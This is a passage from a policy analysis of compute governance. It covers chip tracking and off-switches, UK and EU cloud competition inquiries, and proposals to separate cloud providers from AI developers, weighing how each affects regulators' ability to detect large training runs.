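The first two rows contain everything a basic tracking system needs. Such a system would show how much computing power a company has and where, which a competition authority would also want to know.

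The counters would matter much more for safety. If chips reliably counted their own operations, a regulator could check how much work each chip had done, whoever owned it, and the number of cloud providers would matter far less. Current chips have performance counters, but engineers designed these to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters and another four years to deploy them widely. If chipmakers started now, the counters would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

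Off-switches face a similar delay. In one design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits that stop it from working unless it receives a fresh digital licence. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but their designers have to protect them against an owner who can open the chip, probe it and disturb its power supply. Ansari argues that this protection need not be unbreakable. A government laboratory could defeat it on a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be extremely expensive and would probably leave traces that an inspector could find.

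### A million chips, five owners or two hundred

Cloud remedies could increase the number of chip owners, though not the number of chip designers or factories, and the number of owners affects the work of tracking chips. Suppose there are a million chips, and inspectors can make 50 visits a year, checking 100 serial numbers on each visit. In one market, five companies each have 200,000 chips, spread equally across ten sites. In the other, two hundred companies each have 5,000 chips at a single site. One owner then secretly sells some chips.

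| | Five owners | Two hundred owners |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 50 | 200 |
| Chance that inspectors visit a particular site within a year | 100% | 25% |
| Chance of catching the sale of 5,000 chips | Nearly 100% | 25% |
| Chance of catching the sale of 50 chips | 22% | 16% |

The number of owners hardly matters for small thefts, because inspectors will probably miss them in either market. It matters more for large ones. In the dispersed market, a company could sell all its chips and have a three-in-four chance of getting through the year without an inspection, which might be as long as a front company needs.

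More inspections would solve the problem of dispersed ownership at a modest price. If a visit cost $50,000, visiting all two hundred sites every year would cost $10 million, less than a twentieth of the extra money BIS has requested for enforcement in 2027. The problem is serious mainly if the inspection budget stays fixed while the number of sites grows.

Resales are harder to deal with. If each of the two hundred companies buys chips once a year through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, the registry has to record 800 transfers. If the five large ones each place ten orders and buy directly from a server manufacturer, it has to record only 100. Each transfer is another chance for someone to lie, even though a database can handle 800 entries as easily as 100. Small cloud companies are also more likely to fail, and their creditors will then sell the chips to whoever pays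 most.

Location checks would help most in the dispersed market, because a server can contact a million chips without anyone travelling. Suppose 1% of chips fail to respond at any time because they are broken or switched off. A company with 5,000 chips would normally have about 50 that don't respond, so if it sold 1,000, the number would jump to more than 1,000. At a company with 200,000 chips, the same sale would raise the number from about 2,000 to 3,000, which could more easily be mistaken for an increase in breakdowns. Inspectors could then use their 50 visits to check sites where an unusual number of chips don't respond. This method requires chips new enough to respond, and it makes large owners slightly harder to monitor than small ones.

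### If chip design becomes less concentrated

Competition could also spread to chip design. Google already relies mostly on its own chips, and Amazon designs chips too. Fleet Intelligence is a tool for Nvidia's products, so a regulator would need similar software from every other designer and a common format for the results. A company that designs chips for its own data centres would also be reporting on itself, because there is no sale to record.

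The manufacturer can provide a second record. TSMC makes chips for Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, so a registry that starts with TSMC's output would include all three companies' chips. The Chip Security Act also applies to chips based on their export classification, regardless of designer. Having five or ten designers would complicate the system, but a regulator could still deal with each individually.

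Advocates of tracking also reply that competition develops much more slowly in chips than in cloud services. A neocloud needs chips, a building, electricity and a loan. A new chip takes years to design and produce, and a company that wants to manufacture its own needs machines that very few suppliers make. The argument is strongest for manufacturing, because Google and Amazon have shown that rich cloud companies can become chip designers, but neither has built a factory to compete with TSMC. Ansari warns that the opportunity for hardware-based oversight will be lost if manufacturing spreads, though it has not spread much so far.

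Chinese chips are the more serious exception, because Chinese companies can design and manufacture them without involving an American regulator. The studies Ansari reviews differ on how close these chips are to Western ones. One describes China as generations behind in key areas such as advanced lithography, while another finds some Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. CSET reports that Chinese makers of chip-manufacturing equipment are steadily gaining market share, but that lithography remains one of their weakest areas.

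Tracking could itself speed this up. If a data centre in Malaysia has to install monitoring software, accept inspections and wait for a licence, it has a reason to consider a Chinese chip without those conditions, even a slower one. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to innovate. Light, automatic location checks are less likely to have this effect than long delays. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, complained that honest customers faced a whole new layer of compliance. He was still willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it would help them get their chips approved.

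## The UK and EU cloud investigations and what their remedies would change

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission want to change who competes in the cloud market, which export controls, reporting laws and chip registries are not meant to do. Both authorities have concentrated on AWS and Microsoft Azure. As of 6 December 2026, neither had announced a binding measure against either cloud. The measures they are considering would mostly make it easier for customers to move between providers, and would not change who owns any data centre.

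### What the CMA found in 2025

The CMA began its investigation in October 2023 and finished it on 31 July 2025, according to the case page for its *Cloud services market investigation*. It concluded that competition was "not working well". The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) defines the market as shared processing, storage, networking and other raw computing that customers use on demand without owning the hardware. This definition covers rented AI chips as well as ordinary servers, such as one that hosts a shop's website.

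UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025) reports that spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of that spending. Google had only 5–10%, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, so the UK market is closer to a two-company market than the global one is. Platform services, which are ready-made tools such as databases that programmers build on, were less concentrated. TechFinitive's *UK regulator says Microsoft and AWS monopoly damages cloud competition* puts Microsoft's share at around 30% and Amazon's at 20%.

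Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, and few used several clouds at once. The CMA blamed the egress fees that cloud companies charge for moving data out, and differences between their interfaces, which mean a customer may have to rewrite software before it can leave. It also found that data takes time to travel between clouds and that few engineers know more than one system well.

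Some customers who stay with their provider are presumably satisfied, so low switching doesn't prove that customers are trapped. Rivals can also grow without persuading anyone to switch, because in a market that grows 30% a year, about 23% of each year's spending is new. But a company that keeps its data with AWS will tend to put its next project there too, to avoid the fees and delays, so much of the new spending is probably less open to rivals than it looks.

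The CMA also criticised Microsoft's licensing. Many businesses depend on Microsoft software, and Microsoft makes it more expensive to run on other companies' clouds. TVBEurope quotes the finding that this was harming the competitiveness of Google and of AWS, which leads the market alongside Microsoft.

TechRadar reports that AI had not yet changed the market much but was likely to amplify existing positions. The CMA found that larger providers have lower average costs, and that their heavy investment in cloud and AI "may also deter market entry or expansion by potential rivals", according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. This matters a great deal for AI chips, because a newcomer has to pay for thousands of them before it can serve its first large customer. Cheaper switching would not reduce that cost. The British market shares, like the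 worldwide ones, also don't reliably show who holds the chips.

The group that ran the investigation could have ordered remedies itself, but instead it recommended that the CMA's board give priority to investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services. Parliament created this status in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 for very large companies with both substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. An investigation normally takes nine months and a designation lasts five years.

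Designation lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which set rules for the company's behaviour, and "pro-competition interventions", which address the causes of a problem more broadly. It changes little until the CMA uses these powers. For cloud services, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) lists possible remedies including lower egress fees, fewer technical barriers to switching or to using several clouds, and changes to licensing.

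### The CMA's turn to voluntary promises

On 31 March 2026 the board announced an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software but declined, for now, to open the recommended investigation into either company's cloud services. The law firm Macfarlanes called this a surprise and expected people to ask whether the CMA was using its new powers enough.

Amazon and Microsoft had offered concessions. Microsoft had already dropped egress fees worldwide for customers who switch clouds. According to The Stack, it extended this in the UK to customers who move only one service out of Azure, and to data that travels over Microsoft's own network. AWS made a similar promise to UK customers who move a single service.

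Steptoe, another law firm, saw the decision as part of the CMA's preference for negotiated and proportionate outcomes. It pointed out that cloud computing has no sole supplier, since Google, IBM, Oracle and Alibaba also compete. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* defends voluntary steps as a faster way to get results and says the authority can always return to formal powers. That threat is the main reason for the companies to keep their promises, because the CMA cannot fine a company for going back on a voluntary offer. It can fine a designated company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement.

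On 16 October 2026, the CMA said that AWS and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers to switching clouds and using several at once, and that it would keep a full strategic market status investigation under review (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). The same day, it proposed giving Microsoft that status for its business software, which more than a million British businesses and public bodies use. Salvador (2026) writes in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that the status could lead to rules on bundling, compatibility and customer choice.

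The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page, updated on 2 December, gives no outcome. The consultation has closed, the CMA has published the responses, and it must decide by 13 February 2027. The software case could still affect the cloud market. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the CMA's plans for possible further work include cloud licensing, interoperability and AI features. The CMA might therefore address Microsoft's licence terms without designating Azure.

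### The European inquiries

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes a fixed list of duties on any "gatekeeper", a large platform that businesses need to reach their customers, whereas the CMA designates a company and then writes rules specific to it. A platform normally qualifies as a gatekeeper by passing numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. These thresholds suit app stores better than clouds, because most people who use a cloud do so through another company's website, without knowing it.

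AWS and Azure don't meet the DMA's thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service after an investigation. It opened investigations into both on 18 November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) also announced a third inquiry, into whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both clouds should be treated as gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their large and entrenched user bases, high switching costs, and investments well ahead of competitors'. The Commission also gave AI more weight than the CMA had a year earlier, finding that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in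 customers' choice of cloud and that the two companies appeared to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

Both companies objected. An AWS spokesperson quoted in Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* said that the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud comprehensively and that a second layer of regulation would damage European competitiveness. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and its Gemini AI models.

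AWS is right that the Data Act and the DMA overlap. From 12 January 2027, the Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch, including through egress fees. It also covers providers that would not count as gatekeepers. Providers may still charge customers who use several clouds in parallel for data transfers, but only at cost. The DMA would add duties on interoperability and data portability, and would limit how far gatekeepers can favour their own services.

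The Commission had hoped to finish the two designation inquiries within twelve months, according to PPC Land. In October, Stan (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a decision was in draft, in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, but none came in November. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026) wrote in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designations were coming, but that the Commission had not confirmed this.

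Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply, so a decision in December would take effect in June 2027. The third inquiry covers barriers to interoperability, business users' limited access to data, bundled services and unbalanced contracts, according to Agence Europe. It should report by about May 2027 and may lead to new duties for cloud services. The two companies could therefore be preparing for one set of duties while the Commission drafts the next.

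### Which remedies would add providers

All these measures are conduct remedies. The table sorts them by their likely effect on the number of companies that own large stocks of AI chips. The last two columns are inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Status in early December 2026 | Who would probably gain | New AI compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer for customers who switch | Voluntary in the UK, compulsory in the EU from January 2027 | Existing rivals such as Google and Oracle | Very few |
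| Fairer licences for Microsoft software on other clouds | Possible after the CMA's software decision | AWS and Google | None |
| Limits on bundling and on favouring one's own services | Proposed in the UK for business software, and in the EU through gatekeeper status | Independent software companies and AI developers | None directly |
| Interoperability and data portability | Under review in the UK, and likely in the EU after designation | Existing rivals and specialised clouds | Some, mostly small |

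A competition authority can make the cloud market less concentrated without adding any providers. Authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. If AWS and Microsoft each had 35% of the British market and Google had 7.5%, the three would contribute about 2,506 points to the index. If the two leaders then each lost five percentage points to Google, that contribution would fall to about 2,106. The market would be noticeably less concentrated, but a safety regulator would still have the same companies to supervise.

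If the ten points went instead to ten new clouds with 1% each, the total would fall further, to about 1,866, and the regulator would have ten more companies to deal with. The remedies don't determine which outcome would follow. The CMA's findings on economies of scale suggest that the first is more likely, because a customer who leaves AWS will usually want a similar range of services at similar prices. Microsoft's complaint about Google also supports this view.

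Interoperability could help newcomers more than any other remedy. A neocloud that offers only AI chips is an awkward choice for a hospital or bank whose data sits with AWS, because every transfer costs money and software built on Amazon's tools may not work elsewhere. According to TVBEurope, the CMA thought the leaders' wide range of products was likely to deter smaller providers. If customers could easily combine storage from one company with chips from another, a neocloud would not need to copy the whole range. Most of these customers would adapt or run models, which takes far fewer chips than frontier training, but their payments could help a neocloud borrow for a much bigger cluster.

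Even then, subsidies and loans would probably create more large fleets of AI chips than competition remedies would. The EU separately plans to support "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations within weeks.

### Why frontier developers would hardly notice

Egress fees are a serious expense for a business that stores a lot of data and does little computing with it. Frontier training does far more computing relative to its data, so the fees are a tiny share of its cost. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost nearly $190 million. If a cloud charged 5 cents a gigabyte for egress, moving 15 trillion tokens of training text would cost $3,000. (A token is a fragment of a word, about four bytes long, so the text would take up 60,000 gigabytes.) Moving a finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each,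 would cost $100.

The fees are also too small to stop a developer from dividing one run between clouds. Sending a complete update of the same model from each site every ten minutes for 90 days would cost about $1.3 million per site, or 0.7% of the cost of the run. Newer training methods exchange updates much less often, so their transfer fees would be lower. Moving 100 million gigabytes of video would cost more, at $5 million, but that is still less than 3% of the cost of the run. Free data transfer would therefore give developers little extra help in hiding training runs.

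Fairer licensing would matter even less. AI clusters nearly always run on Linux, an open-source operating system, so the price of Windows on a rival's cloud does not affect where a developer trains. Large developers stay with a cloud mainly because they have long contracts, their software is tuned to one type of chip, and tens of thousands of available chips are hard to find elsewhere. Common interfaces for storage and databases would not remove these obstacles to switching.

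OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several clouds, and they arranged this without help from any competition authority. The CMA wants ordinary British companies to be able to use several clouds too.

### Consequences for safety oversight

Neither of the Commission's two announcements mentions AI safety oversight. They present AI as an industry that depends on cloud computing and adds to demand for it. Press reports and law firms' summaries of the CMA's case similarly describe AI as a product customers should be free to choose or an investment that may keep rivals out. The CMA describes its task as deciding whether competition works well and, if not, how to remedy the harm. That task does not include asking whether a remedy would make a safety regulator's work harder. The judgements that follow are therefore inferences.

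The remedies would do little to weaken current AI oversight in Europe, because little of it relies on cloud providers. The EU's AI Act puts its reporting duties on developers, regardless of how many clouds they use. The remedies would matter more under a scheme like the one Heim and colleagues propose, in which cloud companies would report large training runs.

Such a scheme would lose some information if more customers used several clouds, because each provider would have only part of a customer's record. This would affect the ambitious newcomers that regulators know least about, but rarely the largest developers, whose records are already scattered.

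Common standards could make up for part of this loss. To add up what a customer used at three providers, a regulator has to know whether "accelerator hours" on one bill mean the same as "GPU hours" on another. Cloud companies have made some progress on this for commercial reasons. AWS, Microsoft and Google can all supply billing data in FOCUS, a common format published by the FinOps Foundation, an industry group. Competition authorities mostly want interoperability for moving data and software, so a standard for usage records would probably need a separate decision. If the Commission wrote new duties for cloud services after its third inquiry, it could include such a standard with little extra work.

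The DMA might also help auditors. Gatekeepers must give business users, and any third parties they authorise, free and continuous access to the data generated by their use of the service. A developer could perhaps use this to let an auditor collect its usage records directly from AWS and Azure, instead of relying on the developer's own copies. The developer would have to agree, and lawyers could dispute whether the duty covers detailed hardware readings. The duty would also apply only to gatekeepers, so a developer trying to hide its activity would probably choose a smaller cloud provider.

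Another duty bars gatekeepers from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. If European law later required cloud companies to examine training runs, this duty would already forbid AWS to pass what it learned about a customer's run to its own AI teams. Designation would therefore make it easier for competing developers to accept their cloud provider as a verifier.

The Data Act, however, could cause records useful for oversight to be erased. Once a customer has switched providers, the old provider must erase the customer's exportable data, which can include metadata generated by use of the service. Tax law requires companies to keep invoices, but the detailed readings that help distinguish training from other work might be lost. A European reporting scheme would need a rule requiring providers to keep records after an account closes, like the one in the 2024 American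 proposal, and lawmakers would have to give that rule precedence over the duty to erase.

Easier switching could also weaken a provider's power to cut off a customer, but only if the customer can find another cluster of the same size. If one cloud stops a developer's training job, the developer can move its partly trained model to another, and it will have a stronger right to do so quickly, though the fee it saves is trivial. Cutting off a developer will remain effective while large clusters are scarce, and that scarcity depends far more on how many chips are built and who buys them than on the terms for leaving AWS.

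If a DMA duty did interfere with safety checks, the Commission could exempt the gatekeeper from that duty on grounds of public security, either at the company's request or on its own initiative. Suppose police were investigating a developer and wanted its cloud provider to delay the transfer of a dangerous model. An exemption could allow the delay under the DMA, but the developer would still have separate switching rights under the Data Act, and the authorities would need another legal basis to override those.

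## Proposals to separate cloud providers from AI developers

In the United States, a group of scholars and campaigners wants to bar any company from owning both a cloud and an AI developer. This is their main proposal for the cloud, and they call it structural separation. British and European authorities want to make it easier for customers to leave AWS and Azure, but they have not proposed separating either cloud from its parent company. The American group calls its broader approach antimonopoly policy. Antitrust law mostly acts after a company has abused its power, while antimonopoly policy also sets rules in advance about which businesses a dominant company may own and whom it must serve.

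The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made an early version of the proposal in a 2023 comment to the FTC, which recommended exploring structural measures against the largest cloud companies and the AI models they sell. It argued that start-ups could hardly build their own data centres, so they had to accept credits or other deals from Big Tech firms that had a head start in large-scale AI. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) also discussed separation, along with rules on treating customers equally. The institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that selling cloud services is the quickest way to profit from AI, so cloud owners are best placed to win the AI race.

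### Where the line would run

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, clouds, models and applications. They would bar cloud providers from owning the models and applications that run on their clouds. A cloud provider would then resemble an electricity company that sells the same product to every factory and owns none of them. Their main practical argument is that separation is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business, whereas enforcing a rule against favouritism means examining how the company treated each customer. They leave open whether a cloud provider could keep designing its own chips, as Google and Amazon do.

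One precedent for separation is the Hepburn Act of 1906, an American railroad law. Railroads that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over their competitors', so Congress forbade railroads to carry most goods in which they had an interest. Three years later the Supreme Court weakened the rule by ruling that a railroad could still carry coal from a company in which it merely held shares.

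A similar loophole could defeat much of a law separating cloud providers from AI developers. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and found that cloud companies and AI developers mostly work together through partnerships, not takeovers. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025). An FTC investigation cited in the same paper found that these partnerships involved revenue sharing, exclusive rights, some control over the developer and commitments to spend money on the partner's cloud.

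Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, has drafted sample legislation that would separate businesses selling raw computing and programmers' platforms from those selling AI models, AI applications and finished software. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) would have to divest their cloud businesses, and the new companies could not share staff or directors with the old ones. An agency would sort the clouds' hundreds of products into categories, but the companies would have to separate even if it had not finished. Ramzanali sets no minimum size, so the rule would also apply to a small neocloud that sold its own AI model. Bills introduced in 2021 and 2023 would have let regulators decide platform by platform which businesses created a conflict of interest, but neither became law.

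### Equal access and the power to refuse

Separation alone would not stop a cloud from favouring its best customers. The FTC found that one hyperscaler had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could supply a large AI partner. An independent cloud might do the same for whoever pays most. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add equal-access duties, under which a cloud must accept all customers and charge them the same published prices. They consider these duties second best if used without separation, because a regulator has to look for violations or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

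Equal-access rules could hinder safety enforcement, which relies on cloud providers being free to turn customers away. Ramzanali partly avoids this problem by protecting only "lawful and reasonable use", so a provider could refuse a developer who had broken a licensing rule. Refusing one who merely seemed suspicious would be riskier, because that developer could complain of discrimination. In practice, the regulator would decide when to cut a developer off, rather than the provider. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on access to large-scale compute in any case, so this change would do little harm to their scheme.

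Cloud providers would also have to publish their policies on refusing service. A regulator could use these policies to identify careless providers, but a customer could also use them to find the least strict one.

Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in Winter 2026, combines separation and equal access with customer identification, pursuing competition and oversight together. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a reply in the same magazine from a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, supports customer identification and explains why voluntary checks are not enough. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used AWS to access Nvidia chips that it could not legally buy. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading Chinese procurement documents. AWS's position as the world's largest cloud provider did not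 help the US government detect it.

### Why chips make antitrust easier as well

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argue in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that competition authorities have neglected compute, even though it is easier to deal with than other sources of AI companies' market power. Authorities struggle to compare two companies' data because its value depends on how recent and unusual it is and what the owner may legally do with it. They also cannot easily transfer a research team to a competitor, since the researchers may resign. Chips and data centres are physical, so officials can count them, and an authority can order a company to sell a data centre or give competitors access to it.

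Nearly the same properties make compute useful for competition policy and for safety oversight. An inventory of a cloud provider's chips would help a competition authority calculate market shares and a safety regulator work out which companies could host a very large training run. The two could share the cost of collecting it. However, counting chips does not show how a company uses them. Evidence of favouritism in a queue for chips, or of a false report about a training run, is hidden in allocation records and private contracts.

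Belfield and Hua also say that common security features for AI chips would help oversight, but that a badly designed agreement between chip companies to adopt them could exclude new competitors.

*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023), a later version of the argument, gives the example of splitting one cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres. Ramzanali instead proposes separating cloud businesses from their parent companies, which would leave AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as three large clouds with the same market shares. Splitting each of them in half would create six. Based on worldwide revenue shares for the third quarter of 2026, the three companies contribute 1,293 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration. Separation would leave that figure unchanged, while splitting each company in half would cut it to about 647.

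If the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ operations and there are no other possible hosts, splitting three cloud providers into six would double the largest training run that a developer could hide by dividing it among them, from about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to 6 × 10²⁶. Separating cloud providers from AI developers does not create this problem.

### Why an independent cloud is a better witness

The strongest safety argument for separation concerns the scheme in which cloud providers verify developers' reports. Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also suggest using antitrust law to limit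 the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to lie.

A hypothetical example shows how much ownership can matter. Suppose a developer wants its cloud provider to conceal a $190 million training run. The provider earns a 30% profit on the run, or $57 million, which it would lose if it reported the run truthfully and the regulator stopped it. If the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a false report, a fine of more than $285 million would make lying unprofitable.

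If the cloud also owned 20% of the developer, and stopping the run would reduce the developer's value by $10 billion, the cloud would lose another $2 billion by telling the truth. The fine would then have to exceed $10 billion, and few regulators can impose fines of that size. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would not deter the cloud with or without the stake.

A regulator with limited powers can rely more on a cloud provider that has no stake in an AI developer, because that provider has less to gain from lying. A provider with a stake will not necessarily lie, since its executives also worry about prison and their reputations.

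Separation would deprive cloud providers of some information about AI developers. Microsoft may learn much about OpenAI's plans as an investor and partner, and the FTC found that such partnerships involved information sharing. An independent Azure would know what OpenAI ordered and how heavily it used the chips, but perhaps not why it wanted them. However, orders and hardware readings are more useful for checking the size of a training run than knowledge of a partner's strategy is.

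### When one customer pays most of the bills

A cloud provider can be formally independent and still depend on an AI developer for most of its income. CoreWeave is not a subsidiary of a hyperscaler, but Microsoft supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024. Ramzanali lists OpenAI as both an investor in CoreWeave and a customer. He also describes Stargate, a data-centre venture whose investors include Oracle and OpenAI and which is meant to serve only OpenAI. Neither CoreWeave nor Stargate would become much more independent of OpenAI if Microsoft sold Azure.

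Suppose a customer spends $5 billion a year with a cloud provider and has four years left on its contract. At a 30% profit margin, the provider expects to earn $6 billion. If it thought it would lose the whole contract by reporting honestly, the fine in the earlier example would have to exceed $30 billion, about three times the fine needed for the provider with a 20% stake.

A developer can threaten to leave a cloud provider over reporting only if another provider would not report it. If every large provider has to report and a regulator checks them all, the developer gains nothing by moving. Consistent enforcement can therefore remove much of the pressure that comes from having a large customer, although the provider would not be entirely neutral, because it would still lose some income if the regulator halted the customer's work. Enforcement cannot remove the pressure that comes from owning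 a stake in the developer, because the owner loses money when the regulator stops the developer's work, however strict the other providers are.

If Microsoft divested Azure by distributing Azure's shares to its own shareholders, the same people would at first own both companies. Ramzanali's proposed ban on shared staff and directors would help the two companies act separately while those shareholders traded their shares.

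### Developers that own their chips

Ramzanali exempts in-house compute from his rule. He reasons that companies of every size run their own computers and that a law covering them all would be hard to administer. He acknowledges that developers such as Meta could therefore remain integrated with their data centres.

The exemption affects a large share of frontier compute. Epoch AI estimates that the two main renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for 48% of the five leading developers' compute. Nearly all of their main suppliers had some financial tie to them. Separation could mean that independent providers supply much of this 48%. If Google DeepMind had to rent from a divested Google Cloud, the renters' share would rise to 74%. Meta and SpaceXAI account for the remaining 26%.

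Alphabet might prevent that rise by keeping the data centres that DeepMind uses and selling only those that serve outside customers. Renting DeepMind's compute instead would cost almost $28 billion a year at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, and part of that would be the cloud provider's profit. Software companies have already discussed moving work from the cloud back to their own machines to save money. If Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all kept or rebuilt large fleets for their AI teams, three integrated companies would become six large owners of chips, and three of those six would have no outside provider to check their reports.

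SpaceX both develops models and rents out chips. Ramzanali's rule has no minimum size, so the company would apparently have to spin off its rental business or close it. If it closed the business, it could use the chips itself, and that compute would no longer have an outside supplier.

A separation law would therefore need a second rule for developers that own their chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators inspect these companies directly, and compare them to industrial corporations that run their own banks. They also consider making an operating licence or access to the newest chips conditional on following the rules. An outside auditor with permanent access to the power meters and job records could provide some of the independence of a separate cloud without forcing anyone to sell a data centre. If such audits worked well for Meta, lawmakers could apply them to Google too, and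 the safety case for breaking up Google would be much weaker.

### Four possible markets

The number of cloud providers is a separate question from whether they have ties to AI developers. The table combines the two questions, on the assumption that all providers must report large training runs.

| Market | Advantage for oversight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Few clouds, tied to developers | The regulator has few companies to supervise, and they know their partners well | A cloud profits when its partner avoids scrutiny |
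| Few clouds, independent | The regulator has few companies to supervise, and they have less reason to lie | The clouds may depend on one or two customers, and together they can still decide who gets compute |
| Many clouds, tied to developers | Each cloud has a reason to report its partner's rivals | The regulator has many companies to supervise, and each may protect its own partner |
| Many clouds, independent | A developer that needs several clouds must persuade all of them to lie | A customer can look for the least strict cloud or divide a run into small parts |

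Today's market is closest to the first row. The separation Ramzanali proposes would move it to the second, which is probably the best of the four for overseeing frontier training. Remedies that only help new cloud providers grow could move it towards the third, because these often begin with money or contracts from a developer, as with CoreWeave and Stargate.

Many antimonopoly writers would prefer the fourth market. Whether it is safer than today's market depends on which companies the regulator distrusts. An established developer would find it harder to hide a very large run in the fourth market. Suppose the run needs three cloud providers, each hosts enough of it to have to report it, and each has an 80% chance of reporting honestly. If they decide independently, the chance that all three lie is less than 1%. But an unknown company would find it easier to hide a smaller run, since it needs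 only one careless provider.

A central body that adds up all the cloud providers' reports would be much more useful in the fourth market than in the first, where providers could send it false numbers to protect their partners.

Separation and equal access might also increase the number of frontier developers, since start-ups could rent chips on the same terms as a hyperscaler's own AI team. Narechania and Sitaraman see the added competition as a benefit, but a safety regulator would have more companies to supervise, even if the number of cloud providers stayed at three. Aguirre points out that a more concentrated market might reduce the pressure on developers to race each other, though it would also concentrate power.

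### Public clouds at national scale

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose a public cloud that would compete with private ones. The state would set its prices, which could discourage private companies from charging too much, and researchers could use it to pursue goals that have no commercial value. They also suggest a cooperative research cloud owned jointly by universities, non-profits and government. Another Vanderbilt proposal would create a public cloud in the United States under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president special powers over industry. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, use the term "public compute" loosely for schemes in which governments pay to give particular groups access to computing power. In 2023, Japan's government was planning a supercomputer for AI companies.

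The best-known American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), meant to give academics and start-ups access to compute and data. Its critics doubt that it would create a public cloud at all. *Democratize AI?* (2021), which the AI Now Institute and Data & Society submitted when the government asked for comments on the plan, argued that it fell short of its promise. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, told FedScoop that unless the plan changed fundamentally, it would be a large subsidy to Big Tech, because the government would license the infrastructure from those companies. Narechania and Sitaraman share this concern and want the government to own the machines. The pilot has done little to ease the concern, since Ramzanali cites it as an example of hyperscalers giving cloud credits to researchers.

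Ownership of the machines also matters for oversight. If NAIRR rents from AWS, AWS can still see the work and stop it. A government that owned the data centre would become a new provider with no commercial partner to protect, like California's planned CalCompute but with national resources. However, a government that wanted its own advanced AI for defence might be no more neutral than a company.

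A national cloud would have to be very large to affect the market. Spending $500 million a year at $2 per chip-hour would keep about 28,500 H100s running, less than 0.3% of the world's AI compute if the total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 12 million H100s. That would help many academics, but it would hardly force Amazon to lower its prices. A year of that compute would also be enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so the operator would need safety rules from the start.

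Other governments want local control for reasons unrelated to research. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes countries that insist on full operational control over the clouds they use, and in some cases on majority local ownership. Each new national cloud could add a provider outside American jurisdiction. That provider might be independent of OpenAI and Google but answer to a government that wants a domestic AI developer to succeed.

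### Doubts about more clouds, and the case for large companies

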